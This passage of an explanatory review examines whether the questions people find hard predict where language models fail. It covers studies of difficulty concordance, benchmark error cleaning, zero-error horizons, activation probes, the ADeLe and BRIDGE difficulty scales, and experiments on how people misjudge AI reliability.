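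Accuracy fell as human difficulty rose, and the correlations were high except for the BLOOM models on addition. But improvements from one model to the next came mostly on harder questions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on medium and hard questions but showed no clear gain on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% even at the easiest level. The main exception was GPT-4 on science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty.

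Zhou and colleagues also measured difficulty concordance, a stricter standard than correlation. A model has perfect concordance if it gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. Instruction-trained models were more accurate than raw ones but had lower concordance. Concordance can fall without a model getting worse at anything, because improving only on hard items makes its accuracy vary less with difficulty.

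The way models failed also changed. Raw models often produced text that didn't answer the question, which a user would notice. Instruction-trained models nearly always gave an answer, so many of these obvious failures became plausible wrong answers. In a second study, people often missed such errors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers had rewarded models for sounding helpful and penalised them for hedging, and that larger training sets may contain a greater share of difficult material.

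The evidence is weakest in how it defines "easy". The scale reflects how hard people expected questions to be, and for some kinds of question they expected to fail almost everything. All three of the paper's sample geography questions score above 91 out of 100 for difficulty, so the easiest level of geography questions may not have been easy. The study also excluded models that reason before answering or use tools.

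Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later posted examples from four newer models, including two that reason before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, also found that models could fail the easier question of a pair despite being able to solve harder ones. Hand-picked examples like "yummy" show that the mismatch still existed in those models, but not whether it had become rarer.

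### Easy-item errors in later models

Errors on easy questions are hard to count because many of the questions are faulty. One widely used school maths problem mentions ten cattle stalls and then divides the cows among twenty. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, sampled questions from fifteen popular tests and inspected every one that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory. In one set of arithmetic word problems, bad questions caused 77% of the apparent errors. Without this cleaning, a researcher could easily conclude that models had stopped improving on easy questions when the only remaining errors came from bad ones.

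Thirteen of the cleaned tests use only text and cover material that most adults can handle, such as one-step sums, counting objects and working out what a pronoun refers to. Of their 2,484 questions, Mistral Small failed 213, GPT-4o mini 111, GPT-4o 43 and o1 (at high reasoning effort) 12. The error rate on these easy questions fell from 8.6% in the weakest of these models to 0.5% in the strongest, a much clearer improvement than Zhou and colleagues found.

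The Dutch word puzzles extend the comparison to 2026. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning, accuracy rose by 41 percentage points on the puzzles that none of the three people had solved and by only 16 on those that all three had solved, as Zhou and colleagues would have predicted. But the newer model made 78% fewer errors on the easy puzzles and 60% fewer on the hard ones. A model that already gets most easy items right has few percentage points left to gain on them, so whether progress seems to happen mainly on hard items depends partly on whether it is measured in percentage points gained or in the share of errors eliminated.

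Models have improved on easy items but still get some wrong. In the most recent test, Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts, some with pictures, arranged in families of four similar ones. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model succeeded consistently across its variants and repeated attempts. The best score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, achieved by GPT-6.2 Astra according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

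Scattered errors could produce most of the drop from about 97% to 85.8%, since four independent answers with a 97% chance each would all be right 88.5% of the time. The top models got every family right at least once. If the errors had instead come from a few families that the models couldn't handle at all, the family score would have stayed near 97%.

These percentages also don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose the original prompts partly for their "shock value", meaning that a failure would surprise people. A random sample of simple requests might produce fewer errors.

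### Why correlation says little about a model that rarely fails

The better a model gets, the less a correlation with human difficulty can reveal. Suppose a model answers 1,000 items once each and fails five. Someone ranks the items by human difficulty and correlates the ranks with the model's failures. The 995 successes all tie with one another, so the coefficient can't get far from zero:

| Where the five failures fall | Rank correlation | Failure rate on the 100 easiest items |
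|---|---|---|
| On the five hardest items | 0.12 | 0% |
| Scattered at random | About 0 | 0.5% on average |
| On the five easiest items | −0.12 | 5% |

The three results mean very different things to someone who uses the model for easy work, even though they all look like "no relationship". That person needs to know which five items the model failed.

In a large set of items, the highest possible correlation coefficient is √(3*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of items the model fails. This maximum is 0.87 for a model that fails half the items, 0.52 for one that fails 10% and 0.12 for one that fails 0.5%. A falling correlation may therefore mean only that the model has improved. Researchers can reduce the problem by running each item many times and using success rates, but all the items that the model gets right 50 times out of 50 will still be tied.

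On the cleaned tests, o1 failed 12 questions, or about five in 1,000. Five of the failures were among 195 questions about pronouns, five were among 164 questions from a single reading test, and two were among 274 school maths problems. It made no errors on the remaining ten tests. A user who needs pronouns resolved therefore faces an error rate of 2.6%, about five times the average.

Some model failures are hard to predict from what people find difficult. Vendrow and colleagues found that an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes added one to the result of a division that left no remainder. Asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 students need, it correctly calculated 737 and then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake 20% of the time when the right answer was a prime number, and less often when the answer had many divisors. The number of divisors makes no difference to a person who can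 do the division.

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) proposes directly measuring where a model's errors begin. A model's zero-error horizon is the largest size up to which it solves every instance of a task. GPT-5.2's horizon for multiplication was 126. It got every product of two numbers up to 126 right, but gave 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. Its horizon for deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s was four digits, because it got 11000 wrong. The model had to answer immediately and without a calculator in these tests, and stronger models have since replaced it.

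Models with nearly equal accuracy can have different zero-error horizons. On the 9,801 products up to 99 × 99, two older Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, made 140 and 141 errors, but the smaller model's horizon was 33 and the larger one's was 42. A horizon is fragile, though, because it depends on a single error. When Sato phrased the request differently, the smaller model's horizon rose to 46 and the larger one's fell to 40.

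Proving that a model is safe on easy items also takes many tests. Even a perfect score on 300 easy items is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of about 1%.

### Exam questions that students find hard

The ceiling problem affects perhaps the best-known evidence that larger models don't become more like people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used about 4,200 questions from the American medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test, and the reading and maths parts of the SAT, a test for college applicants. The difficulty of each question came from real students' results, and more than 300 students had attempted each medical question.

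Li and colleagues asked 21 models to estimate how hard the questions were for students. The rank correlation with the real difficulty averaged 0.28. GPT-4.1 had the highest correlation, 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 reached only 0.34. The models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results, especially among the stronger models. Li and colleagues conclude that making models larger does not reliably improve their estimates.

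Li and colleagues' own figures support a more hopeful reading, in which the mismatch shrinks as models become more capable. In all five cases where they tested a smaller and a larger version of the same model (Llama 2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), the larger one did better. GPT-5 is an exception, but it had the best correlation of any model on the medical exam and did poorly mainly on SAT maths. Much of its disadvantage may also be noise. When Li and colleagues averaged each model's estimates over several prompts, including some that told the model to imagine being a weak, average or strong student, GPT-5's correlation rose to 0.47 and GPT-4.1's to 0.51.

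However, estimating how difficult a question is differs from finding it difficult, so Li and colleagues also had the models take the exams. They then used item response theory to calculate each question's difficulty for models from the models' answers. The table shows the correlation separately from the results for "hard" and "easy" questions, which are the third that students found hardest and the third they found easiest.

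| Exam | Correlation of model and student difficulty | Hard questions that over 90% of models solved | Easy questions that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT maths | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The medical exam has the lowest correlation, but it had no easy question that most models failed. Its correlation is low because more than 90% of the models solved 75.6% of all the questions, which left little variation to correlate. SAT maths has the highest correlation but also the most model failures on easy questions, so using the correlation to decide where to trust these models would have led to the wrong choice.

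Some of those SAT maths failures may be due to faulty questions or answer keys. GPT-5 scored 92.4%, below the 95.3% of QwQ-32B, a much weaker open model, which is hard to explain otherwise. The figures also describe what most of the 21 models did, so an easy question that one model fails every time could be missed.

### Reading difficulty from a model's internal activity

A model may contain information about human difficulty that doesn't appear in its answers. As it processes a question, each of its layers represents every token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each number in one of these lists by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the sum matches the known difficulty of some questions, then test whether it ranks other questions correctly. The formula does little computation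 of its own, so if its rankings are accurate, the information must already be in the activations in an accessible form.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained such probes on 60 models, using 500 questions from the American Mathematics Competitions with difficulty values based on students' results. The probes' rank correlations with human difficulty were between 0.82 and 0.89 and rose with model size. Li and colleagues got far lower correlations by asking models, though on different questions.

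But the rise was slight. According to the fitted curve, making a model ten times larger closes about a tenth of the remaining gap to a perfect correlation, which would take a probe from 0.85 to 0.865. Much of the information is also in the wording of the questions. In a later study of the same competition questions, a formula based only on which words they contained, without a language model, reached 0.72 to 0.74.

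Lugoloobi and Russell also trained probes to predict how hard school maths problems were for language models, and the best correlation was 0.58. They suggest that models represent human difficulty better than model difficulty. But human and model difficulty were measured on different sets of questions, and school problems may vary less in difficulty than competition problems, which would lower the correlation whether humans or models had answered them.

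A successful probe doesn't show that the model fails where people fail, or even that the model uses the information the probe detects. Lugoloobi and Russell found some evidence that it does. When they shifted the activations of a small maths model in the direction the probe associated with easy questions, the model repeated itself less and solved more problems. They tried this on only one model.

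Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, made the fairer comparison by training probes for both kinds of difficulty on the same competition questions. One probe predicted students' difficulty and another predicted how often the model itself would succeed. They ran the open model GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort:

| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
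|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's correlation with human difficulty | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Probe's correlation with the model's own success rate | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

As reasoning effort increased, human difficulty remained equally easy to read, but the model's own chances of success became harder to predict. The correlation between human difficulty and the difficulty that the probe predicted for the model fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that human and model difficulty diverge as models reason more.

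At least part of this divergence could come from the ceiling problem. Models fail less often when they reason more, and with only five attempts per question, many success rates would be tied at 100%. A probe trained on such data makes noisier predictions, which correlate less with any other measure. Both correlations fell by the same proportion, about 31%, which noise alone could produce.

At every level of effort, the probe predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did, so the model's activations contained information about its weaknesses that the students' results did not. However, the length of the model's reasoning followed human difficulty more closely as effort increased. The model reasoned at greater length on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably. This fits the earlier evidence that human time predicts a model's effort better than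 its errors.

### Fewer errors in less familiar places

The mismatch is shrinking in the sense that strong models now make few errors on easy text questions, but it is also changing. Older models failed at many things, and human difficulty predicted those failures reasonably well, while the errors newer models still make depend more on other features of a question.

Models can struggle with questions that involve pictures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. Familiarity with a puzzle can also mislead a model. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, found that models which solved well-known puzzles tended to fail versions altered to be trivially easy for humans, apparently because they had memorised the original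 solution.

Models can also lack knowledge of a whole topic. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on quiz questions graded from beginner to expert. On the six topics hardest for models, people did better, and their scores declined gradually as the questions got harder. The models stayed near chance at every level, including beginner. Their flat scores result partly from how the topics were selected, since a model with a very low average can't do well at any level. The selection doesn't explain why people found the beginner questions so much easier than the expert ones.

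In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans presents a mathematical model in which this unevenness persists however good AI becomes. An AI system has the correct answers at points scattered randomly along a line and interpolates between them. A larger system has more of these points, so its average error falls, but some gaps are still much wider than others. A randomly chosen question is more likely to land in a wide gap than a narrow one. On average, the gap it lands in is twice as wide as the average gap, no matter how many points the system has. This result depends on the points being scattered at random, and developers who look for the wide gaps and fill them would do better.

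As models grow, their multiplication errors become more like people's. Sato found that 58% of the smallest Qwen2.5 model's errors differed from the right answer by a multiple of ten up to 100, as happens when people carry a digit wrongly. For the largest model it was 90%. Each tenfold increase in size also lowered the odds of success on products with a carry, relative to those without, by a further 29%. Success also depended less on how often a product appeared in a large collection of web text. Small models seem to have memorised many of their answers, while larger ones seem to follow something like the school procedure and therefore have trouble at the same steps as schoolchildren. Amouyal and colleagues similarly found that larger models ranked difficult sentence structures more as people do, although they tested only seven structures.

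Human difficulty may become a better guide when a larger model learns the procedure that people use, and a worse one when the model fails for reasons that don't affect people. Models increasingly seem to share those reasons. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate models. This may be partly because some wrong answers are nearly right, so good solvers are more likely to choose them. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and still found that more capable models made more similar errors. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend. On the Spelling Bee puzzles, Tuck and Verma found an average correlation of 0.457 between models, higher than any model's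 correlation with people, though they compared models with each other on whole puzzles and with people on single words.

Other errors vary between attempts at the same task. *The Hot Mess of AI* separates this random part of a model's errors from the consistent part, which recurs on every attempt. The random share grew as models reasoned or acted for longer, and in several settings it was larger for more capable models. Human difficulty might still predict how often random errors happen, but no scale of difficulty can predict which attempt will go wrong. Repeating the question can reveal random errors but not consistent ones.

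## Difficulty scales fitted to AI systems

Human difficulty is a poor guide to errors that depend on features people don't notice, so researchers have built difficulty scales for AI systems. Some scales rate how much of each of many abilities an item requires. Others calculate an item's difficulty from many models' answers. These ability ratings predict success well on familiar kinds of task but less well on new ones. The studies behind both kinds of scale did not test whether they can predict failures on items that people find easy, and the way the scales work suggests that they would often miss such failures.

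### Rating what an item demands

Several of the researchers behind the 2024 test of 32 models also worked on ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated items on 18 scales from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high). Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, understanding text and identifying relevant information, and five cover knowledge of different fields. The other two measure how unusual the item is, since a model may have memorised a common one, and its "volume", which reflects how long a competent person would need. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

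These scales are still partly based on human difficulty. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 should be able to solve an item at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4, which is meant to make the levels comparable across scales. Zhou and colleagues derived this rule from education statistics for the knowledge scales and extended it to the others, but they didn't check it by giving the items to people.

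The study covered 16,108 items from 20 existing tests, which required almost 290,000 ratings. People needed 30 to 60 minutes for 50 ratings, so all of them would have taken roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o instead. For each rating, they gave it a description of one scale with three example items per level, and it reasoned step by step before giving a score. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 50 items per scale and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

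Here are some of the ratings for a simple question about a population and a medical question about a 58-year-old man:

| Scale | Population question | Medical question |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 2 |
| Understanding text | 1 | 3 |
| Logical reasoning | 1 | 3 |
| Reasoning about quantities | 1 | 2 |
| Knowledge of applied sciences, including medicine | 0 | 5 |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 0 | 4 |
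| Unusualness | 0 | 3 |
| Volume | 1 | 2 |

Zhou and colleagues then measured a model's ability on each scale. For knowledge of natural sciences, they used only items that demanded at least as much of that knowledge as of anything else. They fitted a falling curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand, and defined its ability as the level at which it gets half the items right. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3. The medical question didn't count towards this figure because it demands more knowledge of applied sciences than of natural sciences.

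Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands can suggest why the model fails. If a model had an ability of 4.3 in both natural and applied sciences, it would be more likely to fail the medical question for lack of medical knowledge, where the demand is 5, than for lack of natural science knowledge, where the demand is 4.

To predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each model on that model's right and wrong answers. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts items using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 2, and estimates the chance of success from the model's record on items in the same group. The forest averages these estimates. Given the 19 numbers for the medical question, it estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly before the model has attempted the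 question.

### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues compared the ratings with two other ways of predicting success from an item's text. One averaged standard numerical representations of the item's words and fed the result to a random forest. The other trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to predict success directly. They measured each method by its AUROC, the chance that it would give a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 1 means perfect sorting, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows averages over 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

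| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Averaged words | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Items from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Items from unfamiliar tests | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings did no better than the trained Llama on familiar tasks, but they did better on unfamiliar ones. Their probabilities were also more accurate, differing from the actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on unfamiliar ones, compared with 4 and 12 for the trained Llama. Predicting from a model's average score alone would give an AUROC of 0.5, because every item would get the same probability.

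Predictions for o1, the strongest of the 15 models, worsened most on unfamiliar tests. Their AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while the AUROC for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. At 0.71, given one item the model fails and one it gets right, the predictor ranks the failed item as safer about three times in ten. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for strong models to a shortage of items hard enough for those models to fail.

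Much of the predictive power comes from features that aren't abilities. A predictor that used only unusualness, volume (an estimate of human time) and the chance of guessing wrong still reached 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on unfamiliar tests. None of the comparisons included error rates measured in humans, so the study doesn't show how much 18 scales improve on a single scale of human difficulty.

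The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Microsoft's announcement, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy for predictions on new tasks for models like GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This figure closely matches the AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 that the paper's 2025 version reports for these models on familiar tasks, but an AUROC is not a percentage of correct predictions.

### Estimating difficulty from models' answers

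Researchers can also measure difficulty without specifying what makes an item hard. They collect many models' right and wrong answers and use item response theory to estimate the item difficulties and model abilities that best fit those answers. This works better than counting failures when different models have attempted different items. Suppose only weak models tried item X, only strong models tried item Y, and half of each group succeeded. If the weak models have an ability of 0 and the strong ones an ability of 2, the difficulties of X and Y are about 0 and 2. With a discrimination of 1, a strong model should solve X 88% of the time and Y 50% of the time.

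These numbers have no natural unit, since adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) gave them a unit by converting difficulty into human time. They fitted a single scale to models' results on METR's tasks and four other tests. For METR's 170 tasks, difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time people need (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied that time by about 2.26. In the example above, Y would take people about five times as long as X.

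BRIDGE reverses METR's method by using models' results to estimate how long a task would take people, which avoids the expense of timing them. On a set of hacking challenges called Cybench, 92.3% of its estimates were between half and double the recorded human time. Estimates from raw success rates were much too short. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also estimated times from the task descriptions, and their estimates were too long.

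Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench challenges that no model had solved, because the models' failures don't show how far beyond them those challenges are. Similarly, when every model solves an item, the results don't show how easy it is. They checked their estimates against human times only for hacking and software repair, and had none to compare when they applied the conversion to office work. The time humans take has predicted AI success less well outside software, so the conversion may be least accurate for the tasks where it would save the most effort.

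The methods need different information before they can make a prediction:

| | Needed to set up the scale | Needed for a new item | Needed for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe | Descriptions of the levels, and human raters to check the ratings | Ratings from a language model | Its answers to thousands of rated items |
| Item response theory | Answers from many models | Answers from several models | Its answers to items of known difficulty |
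| BRIDGE | Answers from many models, and human times for some tasks | Answers from several models | Its answers to items of known difficulty |

The probes that estimate a model's expected success from its internal activity also need a record of its answers, and access to that activity.

### Failures on items that people find easy

ADeLe can make a prediction for an easy item that no model has attempted. But it represents each item only by 19 ratings, so any two items with the same ratings get the same prediction. GPT-5.2 got 126 × 82 right but 127 × 82 wrong when it had to answer immediately. GPT-4o would almost certainly give both problems the same ratings, and the predictor would then give them the same chance of success.

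ADeLe might still identify a whole category of easy items that a model often fails, if the ratings distinguish that category from others. Questions about the position of a letter in a word would be difficult to identify this way, because none of the scales describes how words split into tokens. Such a question could get much the same ratings as other short, simple questions that the model answers correctly.

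The predictor also has few easy items to learn from. Zhou and colleagues used only tests on which GPT-4-level models scored below 75%, so that trivial items wouldn't dominate. Charts from the ADeLe Team show that each scale had at most about 100 items at level 1 that required no other ability above that level. A strong model that fails 1% of easy items might fail one of these or none.

A scale based on models' answers can flag a hard letter question without anyone knowing why it is hard, if other models have already failed it. That might work fairly often, since stronger models tend to share more of their errors, but it wouldn't work for an error that only one model makes. In the version of item response theory that Liu and colleagues use, a more able model never has a lower chance of success on any item. If weak models solve an item and strong ones fail it, the best the method can do is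 set the item's discrimination close to zero, which gives all the models nearly the same chance.

BRIDGE's conversion to human time would hide the mismatch between human and model difficulty. If an item takes people ten seconds but models fail it as often as tasks that take people two hours, BRIDGE would estimate its human time at two hours. A researcher who also timed people could find such items by comparing the estimates with the measured times. But this would work only after models had attempted the items, so it wouldn't help someone decide whether to trust a model with a new one.

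### Whether the scales transfer to newer models

The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method, objects that difficulties calculated from models' answers change as new models and tests replace old ones. If nearly all models have an ability, it explains none of the differences between them, so the statistics won't detect it. As an example, the team cites two studies of language models, one of which found three underlying abilities and the other only one. Liu and colleagues report a similar disagreement. Their method ranked Claude 4.5 Opus above Gemini 3 Pro, while the research group Epoch AI, using item response theory on different tests, ranked Gemini first.

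Liu and colleagues found that their difficulty estimates changed little when they randomly deleted half of the models' results. The new estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original ones. But random deletion leaves both old and new models in the data. A harder test, and one more relevant to users, would be to estimate difficulties from older models alone and use them to predict where newer models fail.

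ADeLe's ratings don't change when new models appear, because they depend on written descriptions. But each predictor of success learns from one model's record, so a new model first has to answer the 16,108 items, or a reduced set of 6,179 that gave nearly the same ability levels. Zhou and colleagues also trained a single predictor on the records of all 15 models, and it did about as well as the separate ones.

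The items may now be too easy. o1 already solved 84.3% of them, and current models would probably produce even fewer failures to learn from. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger models have come out since 2025 and has invited other researchers to help develop new versions. Zhou and colleagues suggest re-rating the hardest items on an extended scale from 5 to 10. That would help predict failures on very hard items but not on easy ones.

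### The blind spots of a language model as rater

The accuracy of an item's ratings depends on how well the rater understands the item. In the question about whether to walk or drive to the car wash, a rater who notices that the car has to be there might give a high score for identifying relevant information. A language model that misses this condition might rate the question as a simple choice about distance, and therefore easy. The predictor would then forecast success on a question that many models fail, because the rater made the same mistake as those models.

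GPT-4o's good average agreement with people doesn't rule this out. The check used only 50 items per scale, so it could easily have missed rare misjudgments, and the sample wasn't chosen to include questions that trick language models.

GPT-4o also judged whether each official answer was correct and whether each question was clear and objective, and Zhou and colleagues removed the items it rated worst, about 16% of the total. A researcher checked 50 of the official answers that GPT-4o had rated as surely wrong, and agreed with 32% of the ratings, disagreed with 6% and was uncertain about the rest. GPT-4o seems most likely to reject a correct answer when it would get the question wrong itself. The filter may therefore have removed some easy questions that models fail, along with the faulty ones.

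GPT-4o's successes on familiar tasks were easier to predict than any other model's. This was true even for the two methods that didn't use GPT-4o's ratings, so the reason is probably not that its ratings reflect what is hard for it. One possible reason is a second filter, which removed items when two AI graders disagreed about whether GPT-4o's answer was right. That may have left fewer grading errors in GPT-4o's results than in the other models'.

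Using human raters would solve only part of the problem. Most people would notice the condition in the car-wash question, but they couldn't tell from a spelling question how a model splits the word into tokens.

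## What supervisors expect and which errors they miss

Most people who supervise an AI system don't have a fitted difficulty scale. They can limit the harm from its errors by predicting where it will fail or by detecting errors in its output. Some errors are hard to predict but easy to detect. When o1-preview unscrambled "myyum" as "mummy", nobody who had seen it unscramble "electroluminescence" would have expected a mistake, but anyone who compares the letters can see it. Many people would expect a mistake in a sum of two 50-digit numbers, but they would have to redo the sum to find it.

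### Expecting AI to find the same problems hard

People who know little about an AI system tend to assume that what is hard for people is hard for the system too. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They tested it with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. Adults recruited online solved 67% on average. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82%, and it got roughly a fifth of the problems wrong whether people found them easy or hard.

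Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to attempt some of the problems and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one, with a bonus for accuracy. The average estimate was 80%, which was almost exactly right. But the estimates fell from about 90% for the easiest problems to 65% for the hardest. Someone relying on them would have trusted ChatGPT too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

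Another 222 people made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty. The gentler slope for ChatGPT could mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto ChatGPT. It could also mean that they think machines are good at maths, since high estimates have less room to fall. The second explanation has some support, because the slope was about as gentle among the tenth of the 222 who had the highest opinion of human solvers.

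Projection also affects what people conclude from a single mistake. Suppose a strong student solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak student solves 80% and 20%. The weak student is 20 times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem, but only twice as likely to fail a hard one. A teacher should therefore think less of a student who fails an easy problem than of one who fails a hard problem. Participants judged ChatGPT the same way. Their estimates of how well it would do on another problem fell further after they saw it fail an easy problem than a hard one, and rose further after they saw it solve a hard problem than an easy one. But this version of ChatGPT failed easy and hard problems equally often, so they could learn nothing from the problem's difficulty.

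ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date. Current models make far fewer mistakes on easy text questions, although some persist, so high expectations on easy problems would now be more accurate. The finding about people doesn't depend on the model, because they formed their expectations from the problems.

### Learning from sixty results

A supervisor watching an AI system should eventually notice that it doesn't share people's difficulties. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 117 participants, using grade-school and high-school problems. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the grade-school problems to people and the high-school ones to the AI. In each of 60 rounds, participants chose who should attempt a problem and saw whether that solver succeeded. They then chose a solver for ten more problems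 of each kind.

Participants chose the best policy less often when Dreyfuss and Raux presented the AI as humanlike. For half the participants, the AI had a name, Morgan, and a humanlike logo, and its sample answers appeared as if someone were typing them. In this group, 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem at the end, and 55% chose the best policy. The other half read about a "black box" with no human features. In that group, 15% gave the AI both kinds, and 73% chose the best policy.

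Dreyfuss and Raux explain the mistake with a mathematical model of someone who projects human difficulty completely. This person sees the AI outperform people on hard problems, concludes that it is more capable, and so expects it to outperform them on easy problems too. If the AI does badly at the first kind of work it gets, the person stops using it altogether and so sees no further results that could correct this low opinion. Gans similarly argues that workers who use AI only where they already trust it may never discover that it has improved elsewhere.

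The experiment is weaker evidence that the belief resists correction. Participants saw only the results of the solver they had picked. If they tried each solver on 15 of the easier problems, they would see, on average, about 12 successes from people and 10 from the AI, a difference that chance could easily hide. The mistake also lowered the score only slightly. Giving the AI all 20 final problems would produce 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box presentation reduced the share who used the AI for everything but didn't increase the share who chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so the later version included the school level.

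General experience with AI doesn't seem to help much either. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user in economic decisions, such as those about risk or generosity. In every decision, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individual predictions also leaned towards the participant's own choice. People who had used generative AI more were no more accurate. These decisions have no right answer, so participants were projecting their preferences onto the AI rather than their sense of what is difficult, but the habit seems to be the same.

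Wrong expectations matter because people act on them. In the experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants handed over more decisions when they were more confident that the AI would be right. How much they knew about AI had no reliable effect on how much they delegated.

### When a mistake looks unreasonable

Projection can also make people abandon a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux worked with a parenting website whose chatbot, Dewey, searches a library of human-checked material for the question most similar to the user's and shows the stored answer. When Dewey fails, it gives a good answer to the wrong question. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install the seat or recommend baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

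In the experiment, 905 parents and prospective parents saw five real exchanges with the chatbot Dewey. The first three answers were helpful and the last two were useless. One group saw useless answers that other parents had rated as reasonable misunderstandings, and the other saw ones rated as unreasonable. Confidence in Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further in the group that saw the unreasonable answers. At the end, 39% of that group asked for a link to Dewey instead of a list of articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, only about 6 people in the group that saw the unreasonable answers (1.3%) and 15 in the other group (3.3%) used it.

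If a librarian answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food, a person could sensibly doubt everything else the librarian said. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people can infer little about Dewey from the same mistake, because its measure of similarity differs from a person's. Users rated most of its answers as very useful. The participants couldn't have known how Dewey finds its answers, so their doubts about it were understandable, even if they lost a good source of advice as a result.

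### Generalising from one answer to another

Users also have to guess what one answer implies about a model's other answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses on questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they kept their original estimate. When they did revise it, they were sometimes wrong even when the two questions looked almost identical. For example, Llama 2 70B correctly worked out who was playing where after members of a football team had swapped positions. People who saw that answer became more confident that the model would get a second question of the same form right, but it got that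 question wrong.

A more capable model can therefore produce worse results in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user gives the first model only arithmetic problems and gets no errors. The same user sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem, trusts it with all mathematics, and gets wrong answers to single-variable problems.

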